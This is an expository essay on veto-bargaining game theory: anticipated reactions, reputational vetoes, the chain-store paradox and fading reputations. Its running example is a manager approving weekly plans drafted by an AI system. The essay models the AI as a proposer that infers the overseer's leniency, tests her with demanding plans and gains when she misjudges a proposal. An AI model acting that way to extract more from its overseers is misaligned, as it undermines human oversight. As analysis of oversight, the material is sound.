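# Whether veto threats stay credible when vetoes are never used

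## What a veto threat is, and why it can work unused

A veto is the power to reject a proposal without the power to rewrite it. Presidents hold one over bills, voters over some school budgets, and people over plans that AI systems draft for them. For example, a company might have an AI system write a plan each Monday for which suppliers to pay first, which shipments to reroute, and which customer accounts to close. The plan takes effect only if a manager approves it, and over a year she approves all fifty-two. One colleague concludes that her approval is a formality and that the company could drop the step. Another concludes that the system can predict well what she would refuse and leaves it out, so her power shapes every plan she sees. Fifty-two approvals are consistent with both explanations. Even if the second colleague is right today, her veto may not still shape the plans after five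 more years without a rejection.

In this example the AI system is the proposer, the party that puts forward a bill, a plan or an action. The manager is the overseer, who can accept or reject the proposal but cannot change its wording. If she rejects it, the status quo, here last week's arrangements, stays in force. A veto threat is the prospect of a rejection, as distinct from an exercised veto, which is an actual rejection. She may announce the threat, for example by saying she will sign nothing that closes an account before someone has phoned the customer, or the proposer may infer it from what it knows about her. The threat is credible if she would actually reject the offending plan when it reached her.

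### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich named the rule of anticipated reactions. He argued that influence is hard to observe because most of it works by changing what people do before anyone has to object. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, was once asked how far public opinion affected foreign policy. He could recall only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought this answer missed most of the public's influence. Officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a decision, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to retreat.

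Friedrich stated the rule more cautiously than people often apply it. He wrote, in effect, that where we observe one or more reversals of a decision, the influence of whoever brought them about probably extends throughout the setting. The rule therefore requires at least one reversal. Friedrich could cite Venezuela, but the manager's record contains no reversal, so the rule as he stated it gives no grounds for inferring or denying that she has influence.

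### The right, the will and the skill

A veto can shape proposals in advance only if the overseer has the right to reject them, the will to do so and the skill to judge which ones deserve rejection. Any one of these can be missing while the other two are present, though people tend to treat them as one.

A safety engineer reads a plan, recognizes that it is dangerous and badly wants to stop it. Her post is advisory, so she has no right to block the plan, and it goes ahead over her objection.

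The framers of the American constitution worried about whether a president would be willing to use the veto. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that if the legislature could set the president's pay at its discretion, the two branches would be separate in name only. In a passage quoted by the writer Tara Ross, he also noted that the British monarch had the right to refuse bills but could be expected to have scruples about using it. Hamilton reasoned that if so powerful a ruler would hesitate, a president with a four-year term would hesitate even more. A king with such scruples may sign a bill even though he understands that it is bad.

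Using a veto well also takes skill. A school board member may have full authority to reject the budget and be entirely willing to do so, but if she cannot read accounts, she will approve a budget that hides a shortfall.

A proposer who knows that someone lacks the right or the will to veto has no reason to hold back. Lack of skill is a little different, because it is rarely total. The board member would notice if the budget abolished the school. A well-informed proposer therefore anticipates only what she would notice and reject, which may be much less than she would reject if she understood everything in the budget. Her veto still influences the budget, but less than she supposes and at the wrong points.

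### A take-it-or-leave-it offer on a line

The standard model of veto threats comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* by Romer and Rosenthal (1978), who had local referendums in mind. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget, the voters approve or defeat it, and the law fixes what the district spends if it fails. The superintendent wants the largest budget that can pass. Because no rival proposal is on the ballot, the voters cannot hold out for the amount they want most.

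Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, recast the model for a Congress and a president. In a simple numerical example, every possible policy is a point on a line, with the status quo at 0. The proposer's favourite policy (its "ideal point") is at 1, and the overseer's is at 0.25. Between any two policies, each side prefers the one closer to its ideal point. The proposer makes one offer, which the overseer accepts or rejects.

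To find out what happens, start from the end. If the overseer rejects, she gets 0, which lies 0.25 away from her ideal point. She will therefore accept anything that is no further away than that, which means anything from 0 to 0.5. An offer of 0.6 would leave her 0.35 away, and she would reject it. The proposer knows this, and of the offers she would accept it picks the one closest to 1. It offers 0.5 and she accepts. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, and remark that nothing of importance hangs on it; an offer of 0.49 would remove the tie.)

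Without the veto, the proposer would have taken 1, so the veto has moved the outcome by half the length of the line without being used. The threat does not depend on reputation, because if the proposer did offer 0.6, the veto holder would do better to reject it, even ignoring any effect on later offers.

In the same example, this power is limited. The overseer ends up exactly as far from her ideal point as she started, so the proposer gets the whole gain over the status quo. The overseer would do better with an offer of 0.3, but she cannot get it by threatening to reject 0.4. That offer is 0.15 from her ideal point and the status quo is 0.25 from it, so a proposer who knows her preferences knows she would accept. The same knowledge makes her threat to reject 0.6 credible, because she prefers the status quo to that offer.

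### Why nobody can read the power of a veto from the number of vetoes

If we keep the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal point at 1, and vary only what the overseer wants, the arithmetic above gives the following.

| Overseer's ideal point | Highest offer she accepts | Outcome | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (no proposal worth making) | none |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
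| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | none |

In the top row the overseer blocks all change. In the bottom row the proposer gets everything it wants, and the veto has no effect. The last column is the same in every row. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't infer the extent of veto power from the frequency of vetoes, and that it would be a mistake to call a veto powerless because its holder seldom uses it. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume, because unused vetoes can be powerful, that the manager's veto is powerful despite her fifty-two approvals, when she may be in the bottom row.

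Cameron and McCarty also consider vetoes that can be overridden. A two-thirds majority in Congress can override a president, so the outcome depends on the "override pivot", the legislator whose vote would complete that majority. Suppose the president's ideal point is still 0.25 and the pivot's is 0.4. The pivot prefers anything up to 0.8 to the status quo, so Congress passes 0.8, and the president signs because he knows a veto would fail. The new policy is 0.55 from his ideal point, more than twice as far as the status quo. Again there is no veto, this time because the president cannot stop the bill.

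Measuring the power of a veto requires looking at outcomes. Cameron and McCarty suggest counting "rolls", cases in which a proposal passes although the overseer preferred the status quo. Their model predicts fewer rolls when the overseer has a veto. Rolls are harder to count than rejections because researchers must know what the overseer thought of the proposals that passed.

The status quo matters as much as anyone's preferences. Suppose that rejection would leave the overseer of the worked example at −0.25 instead of 0, because refusing the plan means that the warehouse stands idle for a week. Refusal now leaves her 0.5 away from her ideal point, so she will accept anything up to 0.75, and the proposer offers her exactly that. Romer and Rosenthal use "threat" to mean that the proposer confronts the voters with the consequences of saying no. The worse those consequences are, the more the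 proposer can extract. Their example is Oregon, where a school district could levy without a vote only an amount that grew by 6 per cent a year from a base set in 1916. Districts with a low base faced something close to zero spending if the voters refused. The model predicts that, other things equal, these districts would end up with larger budgets than those with a substantial base, but in 1978 Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the statistical test. By the same logic, the manager's veto threat is worth more if her company can get through a week without a new plan.

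### What repetition changes, and what it leaves alone

The one-offer model is artificial, because legislatures can pass a bill again after a veto. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, showed that the outcome is the same when the proposer may keep making offers until the overseer accepts one. The overseer gains nothing by refusing repeatedly, regardless of the number of rounds or how patient the two sides are.

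Cameron and McCarty sketch the reasoning, which again works backwards from the last round. In that round the proposer offers 0.5 and the overseer accepts, ending up 0.25 from her ideal point. If she rejects an offer one round earlier, she spends that round at the status quo, 0.25 away, and the last round at 0.5, also 0.25 away. If she accepts, the offer stays in force for both rounds. Accepting is therefore at least as good as rejecting whenever the offer is within 0.25 of her ideal point, which is the same condition as in the last round. Discounting the future doesn't change this, because it scales both sides of the comparison by the same factor. The same argument applies to any number of rounds.

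The argument needs more care when there is no last round. In endlessly repeated games, players can usually sustain almost any division of the gains if they can punish each other for departing from it. Primo found that these results, which game theorists call folk theorems, do not apply here. The worst either side can do is hold the other to the status quo, so neither has a punishment that could enforce a different bargain. The only exception is when the overseer is infinitely patient, which Cameron and McCarty treat as a curiosity.

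Primo's repeated bargaining concerns one issue and ends as soon as the overseer accepts, whereas the manager faces fifty-two separate plans. If both sides know which plan will be the last, the backward argument still works: the last plan will be at 0.5 whatever happened earlier, so rejecting a plan in March won't get her a better one in December. If the series has no known end, she may be able to do better. For example, the proposer might offer 0.3 every week until she accepts anything higher, and 0.5 every week after that. Rejecting 0.4 would leave her slightly worse off this week, since she prefers 0.4 to the status quo, but accepting it would leave her 0.2 worse off on every later plan. If she gives next week's plan at least half the weight of this week's, she will turn down anything above 0.3, and the proposer, knowing that, offers 0.3. Here too she never rejects a plan. Under full information,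 then, an unused threat can last indefinitely, and in an open-ended relationship it can be stronger than in the one-offer model.

### What the result takes for granted

Everything so far depends on three premises.

Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge the first assumption, that the proposer knows the overseer's preferences. Their model of voters and a superintendent assumes certainty, and they leave uncertainty to later work. According to Cameron and McCarty, few of the basic model's restrictive assumptions matter to its prediction that no vetoes occur, but this one does. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, likewise call full information an important benchmark that is too strict for many applications. If the proposer is unsure how demanding the overseer is, it will sometimes ask for too much, and the overseer may even have reason to reject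 an offer she likes.

The second premise is that the overseer's preferences don't change, because the backward argument uses the same ideal point in every round. In the model, a manager who has grown more tolerant over the year counts as a different overseer, as does a new manager in the same job.

The third assumption is that the overseer sees what the proposal contains and judges it correctly. This is easy to miss because it is implied by the notation. A proposal is a number on a line, which the overseer compares with her ideal point and the status quo, and the model doesn't allow her to mistake a 0.9 for a 0.5.

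These premises fail in different ways, and a record of approvals reveals only some of the failures. Suppose the proposer wrongly believes that the overseer's ideal point is 0.4. It offers 0.8 and she rejects it, which exposes the error. If it had erred in the other direction and offered 0.2, she would have accepted and nobody would have learnt anything, but she would also have been better off than under the correct offer. A shift in her preferences works in much the same way, because she rejects an offer that has become unacceptable to her. But suppose the true proposal is at 0.9 and looks to her like 0.5. She accepts it and ends up 0.65 from her ideal point, far worse off than if she had refused, and the record shows one more approval, exactly as it would if the veto were working perfectly.

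The full-information model shows that a veto can be powerful without ever being used, and that a run of approvals is not evidence of weakness. But it cannot be used to determine whether disuse does damage over time, because it assumes that the proposer knows the overseer's preferences and that the overseer judges correctly. Those assumptions rule out the possibility that the proposer begins to doubt the overseer's preferences or that the overseer's judgment gets worse.

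Two claims about disuse therefore remain open. The first is that proposers who have not seen a rejection for years come to suspect that the overseer is unwilling to veto anything, and start asking for more. The second is that an overseer who has not had to find a reason for rejecting anything for years may lose the skill to recognise one. Either could be true without the other. For example, proposers could still fear a manager's veto long after she had stopped being able to tell a bad plan from a good one.

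## Vetoing to show what kind of overseer one is

In the full-information model, the proposer learns nothing from the overseer's decisions because it could have predicted them. If the proposer is unsure what the overseer wants, it does learn from her decisions, which gives her a reason to reject a proposal she rather likes. Suppose the manager receives a plan that is slightly better than last week's arrangements. If she rejects it, she loses the small improvement, but the AI system may conclude that she is harder to please than it had thought, and next week's plan may suit her much better.

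In a reputational veto, the overseer rejects a proposal she prefers to the status quo in order to influence later proposals. This makes sense only if there are at least two types of overseer whom the proposer can't tell apart. A firm overseer rejects demanding proposals because she prefers the status quo, while a lenient one would accept them if she considered only the present case. The overseer's reputation is the probability the proposer assigns to her being firm, and a lenient overseer can try to raise it by rejecting demanding proposals too.

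This looks like ordinary prudence, but game theorists at first found it hard to explain why rational people would do it.

### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain store that faces one potential competitor in each of its markets. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened to those before it. When one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides.

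Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assign payoffs to the story. Sharing a market is worth 0 to the chain, a price war is worth −1, and having a market to itself is worth more than 1. A competitor gets 0 by staying out. If it enters, it gets, say, 0.5 when the chain shares the market and −0.5 when the chain fights.

The prediction is that every competitor enters and the chain never fights, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. In the last market, nobody is left to frighten, so the chain will share, and the last competitor, knowing this, will enter whatever happened earlier. In the next-to-last market, a price war would therefore cost the chain 1 and deter no one, so it shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation,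 Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how strange this is, since even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it to share.

Selten found the game-theoretic reasoning clear, but he did not think well-informed people would play like this. He concluded that explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

The chain corresponds to a lenient overseer, entry corresponds to a demanding proposal, and a price war corresponds to a veto. If everyone knows that the overseer is lenient and how many proposals are still to come, she cannot scare anyone by rejecting a few. The argument works backward from the last proposal, as it did for the manager who could not win a better plan in December by rejecting one in March.

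### A doubt of one in a thousand

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but made the competitors uncertain about the chain. The competitors think there is some chance, perhaps a very small one, that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. This gives even a "weak" chain a reason to fight, because the competitors will still think it may be strong. If it shares even one market, everyone knows that it is weak, Selten's argument applies to the remaining markets, and all the remaining competitors enter.

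With the payoffs above, a competitor stays out when the probability that the chain is strong exceeds (1/2)^n, where n is the number of competitors still to decide, including this one. The threshold is 1/4 with two left and 1/1024 with ten, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep competitors out until fewer than ten remain.

Near the end of the game, the chain's reputation may no longer keep competitors out. Suppose the competitors start with a probability of 1/10 that the chain is strong. With four competitors left, that is above the threshold of 1/16, so the next one stays out. With three left, it is below the threshold of 1/8, so the next one enters. A weak chain then fights with probability 1/3. If it always fought, the remaining competitors would learn nothing from a fight. If it always shared the market, a fight would prove that the chain was strong,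 so a weak chain would gain by fighting. Since a strong chain always fights, competitors who see a fight at this stage raise their probability that the chain is strong from 1/10 to 1/4.

Milgrom and Roberts reached much the same result with competitors who have a different doubt. These competitors suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as "always fight", without calculating at all. In the model, a chain that does always fight has to do so only a limited number of times. Suppose every competitor values staying out at 0.75 or more, on a scale where entering and meeting a price war is 0 and entering and sharing the market is 1. If competitors initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the chain always fights, such a chain will face at most four entrants, however many markets it has. The limit is nine at one in a million and fourteen at one in a billion. Milgrom and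 Roberts conclude that a credible threat of this kind will rarely need to be carried out.

Two features of Kreps and Wilson's model matter for an unused veto. First, when a competitor stays out, the others learn nothing new about whether the chain is strong. A decade without entry therefore leaves its reputation intact, although this depends on the assumption that the chain is the same type at the end of the decade as at the start. Second, if the chain shares a market even once, it loses its reputation for good. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they built the model this way, and suggest that reputation is powerful partly because it is so fragile, since a weak chain fights hard to keep something it can lose in one move.

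### A president on two issues

McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, applied the idea to presidents. As Cameron and McCarty summarize the model, Congress and the president deal with two separate issues in turn. Congress makes one offer on each, and if the president vetoes it, that issue stays at its status quo. The president's ideal point is the same on both issues, but Congress doesn't know it, so Congress may learn from his response to the first bill what to put in the second.

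A numerical example illustrates the incentives, using figures that Cameron and McCarty chose for a related problem. The status quo is 0 on both issues, and the proposer's ideal point is 1. A firm overseer's ideal point is 0.25, and a lenient one's is 0.6. Each side's payoff is minus the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, and both sides weigh the two rounds equally.

If there were only one round, the proposer would choose between offering 0.5 and offering 1. A firm overseer accepts anything up to 0.5, and a lenient one accepts anything up to 1.2. An offer of 0.5 therefore always passes, but it leaves the proposer 0.5 short of its ideal. An offer of 1 gives the proposer its ideal if the overseer is lenient, but a firm overseer vetoes it and leaves the proposer 1 short. The proposer does better offering 1 when the probability that the overseer is firm is below 1/2, and 0.5 when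 it is above.

With a second round, a lenient overseer may veto an offer that she prefers to the status quo. If the first offer is 1, accepting it leaves her 0.4 from her ideal point and vetoing it leaves her 0.6 away, so a veto makes her 0.2 worse off in that round. In the second round, a proposer who thinks she is lenient will offer 1 again (0.4 away), while a proposer who thinks she is firm will offer 0.5 (0.1 away). Being thought firm therefore gains her 0.3, which exceeds the 0.2 loss, so she vetoes the first offer if doing so would convince the proposer that she is firm.

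The proposer can work this out too, and can make her lose more by vetoing if it offers something she likes better. At 0.9 she is 0.3 from her ideal point if she accepts and 0.6 if she vetoes, so she loses 0.3 by vetoing, exactly what she could gain from it. She is indifferent, and as before we assume she accepts. A firm overseer still vetoes 0.9, because it is above her limit of 0.5.

Suppose the proposer initially believes there is a 0.2 probability that the overseer is firm. It can compare three opening offers by the total distance from its ideal point that it expects over both rounds.

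If the proposer opens with an offer of 0.9, a lenient overseer accepts and the proposer loses 0.1. Her acceptance shows that she is lenient, so the proposer offers 1 in the second round and loses nothing more. A firm overseer vetoes the first offer, and the proposer loses 1. It then offers 0.5 and loses another 0.5. The overseer is lenient with probability 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.38.

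If the proposer opens with an offer of 0.5, it loses 0.5 and learns nothing about the overseer, since both types accept. It still thinks the overseer is unlikely to be firm, so it risks an offer of 1 in the second round and loses another 0.2 on average, for a total of 0.7.

An opening offer of 1 is harder to work out, because a lenient overseer faces the same dilemma as the weak chain. If she always accepted, a veto would prove firmness, so she would want to veto too. If she always vetoed, a veto would leave the probability of firmness at 0.2 and the proposer would offer 1 again. The only consistent rate is for her to veto one time in four. Out of a hundred overseers, the twenty firm ones and twenty of the eighty lenient ones then veto, so after a veto the proposer puts the probability of firmness at one half and is indifferent between its two possible second offers. If it offers 0.5 two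 times in three, the lenient overseer's expected gain from a veto is two thirds of 0.3, which equals the 0.2 she loses by vetoing. The proposer meets a veto 40 per cent of the time and loses 1.5 over the two rounds each time, so its expected loss is 0.6.

So it opens with 0.9. A lenient overseer accepts and then gets 1.

At a prior of 0.7, by contrast, the proposer loses least by offering 0.5 on both issues. That loses it 1 in total, whereas opening with 0.9 would lose it 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.08. Opening with 1 would be worse still, because lenient overseers would have every reason to veto it. Even if they all did, the proposer would still think that an overseer who vetoed was probably firm, and would offer 0.5 next. Both types accept 0.5 both times, so no veto ever occurs.

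The same comparisons at other priors give the full pattern.

| Probability of firmness at the start | First offer | A lenient overseer | A firm overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 1 | usually accepts, occasionally vetoes | vetoes |
| 1/16 to 9/14 | 0.9 | accepts, then gets 1 | vetoes, then gets 0.5 |
| above 9/14 | 0.5 | accepts, then gets 0.5 | accepts, then gets 0.5 |

### Concessions without a veto

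Reputational vetoes occur only in the top row, where the proposer is so confident of dealing with a lenient overseer that it accepts an occasional bluff. At a prior of 0.05, for instance, a lenient overseer vetoes the first offer about one time in nineteen. In the middle row she never casts a reputational veto, but the possibility of one still changes the first offer. At a prior of 0.2, the proposer would offer 1 if there were only one round, but it offers 0.9 when a second round follows, conceding 0.1 to remove her reason for bluffing. McCarty makes the same point about presidents in the abstract of his paper, which says that the implicit threat of building a reputation can make the legislature more accommodating.

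The concession also gives the proposer information about the overseer. An offer of 0.9 is a testing proposal, which a firm overseer would reject and a lenient one would accept. An offer of 1 is a worse test, even though it looks stiffer, because some lenient overseers would reject it too.

The bottom row has a different explanation. At a prior of 0.7, the proposer would have offered 0.5 even in a single round, because it fears that the overseer really is firm. A lenient overseer benefits from that fear without doing anything to create it. After two approvals, the proposer still puts the probability of firmness at 0.7, because it learned nothing from either one. In the middle row, a lenient overseer also approves twice, but by the end the proposer knows she is lenient.

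A longer future does not always help a lenient overseer. At a prior of 0.6, a single-round proposer would offer a safe 0.5. With two rounds, it opens with 0.9 because it can apply what it learns to the second issue, and its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.94. The lenient overseer, who would have received 0.5 twice, now gets 0.9 and then 1. The prospect of a second round makes her more willing to bluff, but it also makes the proposer more willing to test whether she is lenient.

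### The honeymoon and the last round

In the second round of the example, the lenient overseer accepts an offer of 1. A veto would still leave her 0.2 worse off, and there is no third issue on which to gain the 0.3. The motive for a reputational veto always disappears in the last round, and a proposer who knows how many rounds there are can predict this.

McCarty's model therefore allows for a "honeymoon", in which Congress is accommodating early in a president's term and becomes less so as the end approaches. Congress gives way because the more bills a president has ahead of him, the more he could gain from looking difficult, rather than out of the post-election goodwill the word usually suggests. If two issues were still to come after the present one, passing for firm on both would be worth 0.6 to the lenient overseer, as much as she would gain from getting her favourite policy today. If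 accepting would expose her as lenient and a veto would convince the proposer that she was firm, no offer would leave her strictly better off accepting.

The two-round example shows the motive for vetoing more clearly than it shows a honeymoon. A lenient overseer gets a better offer first and a worse one later, but a firm overseer vetoes 0.9 and then receives a better offer of 0.5. Averaged over both types at a prior of 0.2, the policies that pass are at 0.9 in both rounds, so accommodation does not decline. At a prior of 0.1 the average moves from 0.9 to 0.95, consistent with the honeymoon prediction, and at 0.7 it stays at 0.5. Whether a honeymoon appears should therefore depend on how firm Congress thought the president was when he took office.

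They should also depend on how far apart the two sides are. If the proposer's ideal point were 0.4 instead of 1, both types of overseer would accept it, so a lenient one would gain nothing by pretending to be firm. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect the decline under divided government but no honeymoon when the same party controls Congress and the presidency.

### When the rejected bill can come back

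So far each issue has had one offer. Cameron and McCarty designed the figures 0.25, 0.6 and 1 for a different situation, in which Congress can revise a vetoed bill and send it back. There, a lenient overseer who rejects 1 hopes to get 0.5 on the same issue, and if she does, she has given up nothing by vetoing. But the bill may never return. Compared with accepting 1, she gains 0.3 if it returns as 0.5 and loses 0.2 if it dies. These balance when the probability that it dies is 0.6. Below that, she is tempted to veto an offer she likes.

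Primo's result that repeated offers bring the overseer nothing depends on the proposer knowing her preferences. If the proposer doesn't know them, the overseer can gain by refusing the first offer.

Cameron and McCarty describe earlier work by Cameron, who argued that minor bills tend to die after a veto, while major ones have powerful supporters who bring them back. His model predicts that when presidents disagree with Congress, they will veto important bills more often than minor ones. It also predicts that vetoes of important bills should become rarer at the end of a legislative session, when no time remains to pass a better version. Congress knows this and makes tougher offers near the deadline, but not tough enough to cancel the effect.

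### What reputation needs in order to work

These results depend on conditions that may not hold for a given overseer.

A veto on one issue shows how the overseer will treat the next only if the two issues are similar. In McCarty's model, a veto on the first issue is informative about the second because the president has the same ideal point on both. Cameron and McCarty report that many of the predictions still hold if his preferences on the two issues are only highly correlated. In the example, a veto is worthwhile only if it raises the AI system's estimate of the probability that the manager will be firm on the next issue to at least 1/2. If she rejects a plan because it reroutes shipments through a port she distrusts, the AI system may conclude that she is strict about ports and learn nothing about how she would treat a plan to close customer accounts.

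She also has to care enough about next round's payoff. If she values it less than two thirds as much as this round's, the 0.3 is worth less than 0.2 to her now, and the proposer can open with 1. The same goes for a manager who thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that she will still be approving plans next month. Milgrom and Roberts expect people in general to invest more in a reputation the more often, and the sooner, they can use it.

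A reputational veto works only if the proposer knows the earlier decisions, though it need not be the same proposer each time. Kreps and Wilson's basic result is the same for a series of different competitors as for one competitor with repeated chances, so long as each knows the history. But if the manager's AI system drafts each plan with no record of her past rejections, she loses a good plan by vetoing it and gains no reputation.

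The proposer must also be uncertain, though the uncertainty can be tiny and need not concern the overseer's preferences. Kreps and Wilson describe a case in which every competitor knows that the chain is weak, but none is sure that the others know it. Each may then stay out, expecting the chain to fight to impress the rest. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that the chain is weak, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson rightly call this a very strong assumption for any real situation.

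The theory has a weakness: if a doubt of one in a thousand can reverse the outcome, the result depends on which doubt the modeller adds. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could get any result by choosing the doubt cleverly, and they wrote that nothing in game theory would help with the choice. Their model includes a small probability that the chain enjoys fighting. A proposer might just as well suspect that its overseer approves everything without reading it. Milgrom and Roberts included a similar type, a chain that always shares, and found that its main effect was to encourage an early test. The models therefore show that a reputation for firmness can work, but whether it works on a particular proposer depends on which doubts that proposer has.

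In these models, only the overseer has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single competitor who returns repeatedly and whose own toughness is in doubt. Both sides then have a reason not to give way, and the result resembles a game of chicken, with each fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will stop first. A Congress that faces the same president for years may want a reputation for persistence, in which case we should expect actual vetoes, not just the prospect of them.

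The overseer may also have more than one audience. Cameron and McCarty describe a "blame game" in which Congress knows the president's preferences but voters do not. Congress sends him a bill it expects him to veto, so that the veto will make him look extreme to voters. A reputation for firmness that helps him with Congress can therefore hurt him with the public.

### Saying it instead of doing it

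A lenient overseer loses a lot by using a veto to communicate. She could instead announce that she will reject anything above 0.5. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann 2000) compares two theories of how such an announcement might work.

In Ingberman and Yao's theory, a threat is a commitment. The proposer knows the overseer's preferences, and the overseer publicly names the proposals she will accept. If she later accepts anything else, she suffers a penalty, such as the embarrassment of a broken promise. Cameron and colleagues give the example of Ronald Reagan, who announced that he had his veto pen ready for any tax increase Congress sent him.

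The firm overseer of the earlier full-information example could not credibly threaten to reject 0.4. Suppose that she now announces she will reject anything above 0.25, her ideal point, and that breaking her word carries a penalty of 0.25 in embarrassment. Accepting 0.4 would give her a total loss of 0.4, which is 0.15 in distance plus the penalty, while rejecting it would give her a loss of 0.25. Her threat is therefore credible, as it would be for any offer above 0.25. The proposer's best offer is 0.25, so she gets what she wants without a veto. This result depends on the penalty, which the theory takes as given. If nobody would notice or care that she had broken her word, the announcement would change nothing.

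In Matthews's theory, the overseer faces no penalty for what she says, whether or not she means it, which is why game theorists call it "cheap talk". Her words can still influence a proposer who is unsure of her preferences. They do not in the running example, which has only firm and lenient types, because the lenient overseer would claim to be firm to get 0.5 instead of 1, and the proposer would learn to ignore the claim.

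Announcements begin to affect the offer when some overseers have no wish to bluff. Suppose there is also an accommodating type, with an ideal point at 0.9, who prefers 1 to 0.5. The probabilities are 0.4 for accommodating, 0.2 for lenient and 0.4 for firm. Without any announcement, the proposer offers 1, since 60 per cent of overseers would accept it. If the overseer speaks first, the accommodating type gives the go-ahead and receives 1, while the other two types threaten a veto. Two thirds of those who threaten are firm, so the proposer offers them 0.5. The lenient overseer is bluffing, because she would have accepted 1, but the proposer cannot tell her from a firm one. The proposer also benefits, ending up 0.3 short of its ideal on average, compared with 0.4 when nobody speaks.

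Matthews proved that such talk can at most separate overseers who give the go-ahead from those who threaten. It can't reveal how firm a threatening overseer is, because each type would send whichever message brought the better offer. Cameron and colleagues give the example of Bill Clinton's warning that he would veto a foreign aid bill if it passed "in its present form". They tested both theories against presidential bargaining and found that Matthews's fitted better.

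In Ingberman and Yao's theory, an overseer who accepts what she swore to reject suffers an immediate penalty, whereas in Matthews's she suffers none. In the example, the proposer gives way before the overseer has to decide, so it never discovers that she was bluffing.

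## How a reputation for vetoing fades and is renewed

If no proposer calls the lenient overseer's bluff, years of approvals need not weaken her protection.

### Why approvals alone change nothing

Let p be the overseer's reputation, the probability that she is firm. Suppose the proposer offers 0.5, which both types accept. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her reputation after she accepts:

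p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

The 1s multiplying p and 1 − p are the probabilities that a firm manager and a lenient one accept. Because they are equal, they cancel, so neither the first approval nor the fifty-second changes the manager's reputation. Her record of approvals lowers her reputation only if it includes plans that a firm manager might have refused.

The two probabilities must be exactly equal for this to hold. Suppose the AI system aims at 0.5 but sometimes misjudges, so that one plan in fifty contains something a firm manager would refuse, and the system can't tell which one. A firm manager then approves 98 per cent of plans and a lenient one approves them all. Each approval multiplies the odds that she is firm by 0.98. If her reputation starts at 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), fifty-two approvals bring the odds down to 1.4 to 1 and her reputation to 0.58. A long run of approvals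 is therefore evidence that she is lenient when the system knows it predicts her badly, but tells it almost nothing when its predictions are almost perfect.

### Accepted tests and empty threats

Accepting a testing proposal damages her reputation much faster. If the proposer offers 1 and a firm overseer never accepts that, a single acceptance reduces her reputation to zero. If a firm overseer would overlook the problem one time in ten, an acceptance multiplies the odds that she is firm by 0.1, so a reputation of 0.8 falls to 0.29.

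A manager loses more reputation by approving a plan she threatened to veto than by approving the same plan without having made a threat. Suppose she announces that she will refuse any plan that closes an account before someone has phoned the customer, then approves a plan that does this. The system has little reason to treat the approval as an oversight, since she had said what she would be checking for. If a firm manager would miss the closure only one time in fifty after such an announcement, and lenient managers are equally likely to make the same announcement, her reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.07.

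### Fourteen quiet rounds

An overseer's reputation for vetoing can also fade when nothing she has accepted suggests she is lenient, because an overseer who was firm in March may not be firm in December. She may have grown more tolerant, or the company may have replaced her without telling the system.

The firm and lenient types from the two-round example, with ideal points at 0.25 and 0.6, can show how fast this happens. We assume for now that a lenient overseer judges each plan on its merits and never bluffs, so a veto proves that the overseer is firm. In each round after the veto, she has a 5 per cent chance of turning permanently lenient without the proposer seeing it. The proposer offers 0.5 every round, and only the passage of time gives it reason to doubt that she is still firm.

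After t rounds her reputation is 0.95^t, which is 0.51 after thirteen rounds and 0.49 after fourteen. A short-sighted proposer, one that considers only the present round, offers 1 once her reputation is below the one-round threshold of 1/2, so it tests her in the fourteenth round. The timing depends heavily on how often overseers change and how far the veto raised her reputation.

| Chance per round of an unseen turn to leniency | Rounds until a test, if the veto proved firmness | Rounds until a test, if the veto raised the reputation only to 0.8 |
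|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 47 |
| 2% | 35 | 24 |
| 5% | 14 | 10 |
| 10% | 7 | 5 |

The last column allows for lenient overseers who sometimes bluff by vetoing. They have good reason to, since losing 0.2 on one veto could bring them many rounds of offers at 0.5 instead of 1. As more of them bluff, a veto becomes weaker evidence that the overseer is not lenient, and the next test comes sooner.

With weekly plans, a 5 per cent weekly chance of a change means a test about once a quarter, and a 1 per cent chance means one every sixteen months. If the manager's system had conclusive evidence at the start of the year that she was firm, her fifty-two approvals are compatible with a working veto as long as the weekly chance is below about 1.3 per cent. Above that, a short-sighted system would have tested her within the year.

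### The test supplies the veto

When the offer of 1 arrives, a firm overseer rejects it. Her reputation returns to 1, and the proposer goes back to offering 0.5. She has renewed her reputation without having to reject a plan she found acceptable. She is also no worse off in that round, since an offer of 0.5 would have left her no closer to her ideal point than the status quo does. The proposer is worse off, because the outcome is 1 away from its ideal point instead of 0.5. An overseer who rejects an acceptable plan in the seventh round to keep up her reputation is only proving her firmness earlier than the fourteenth round, when the proposer would have tested it anyway.

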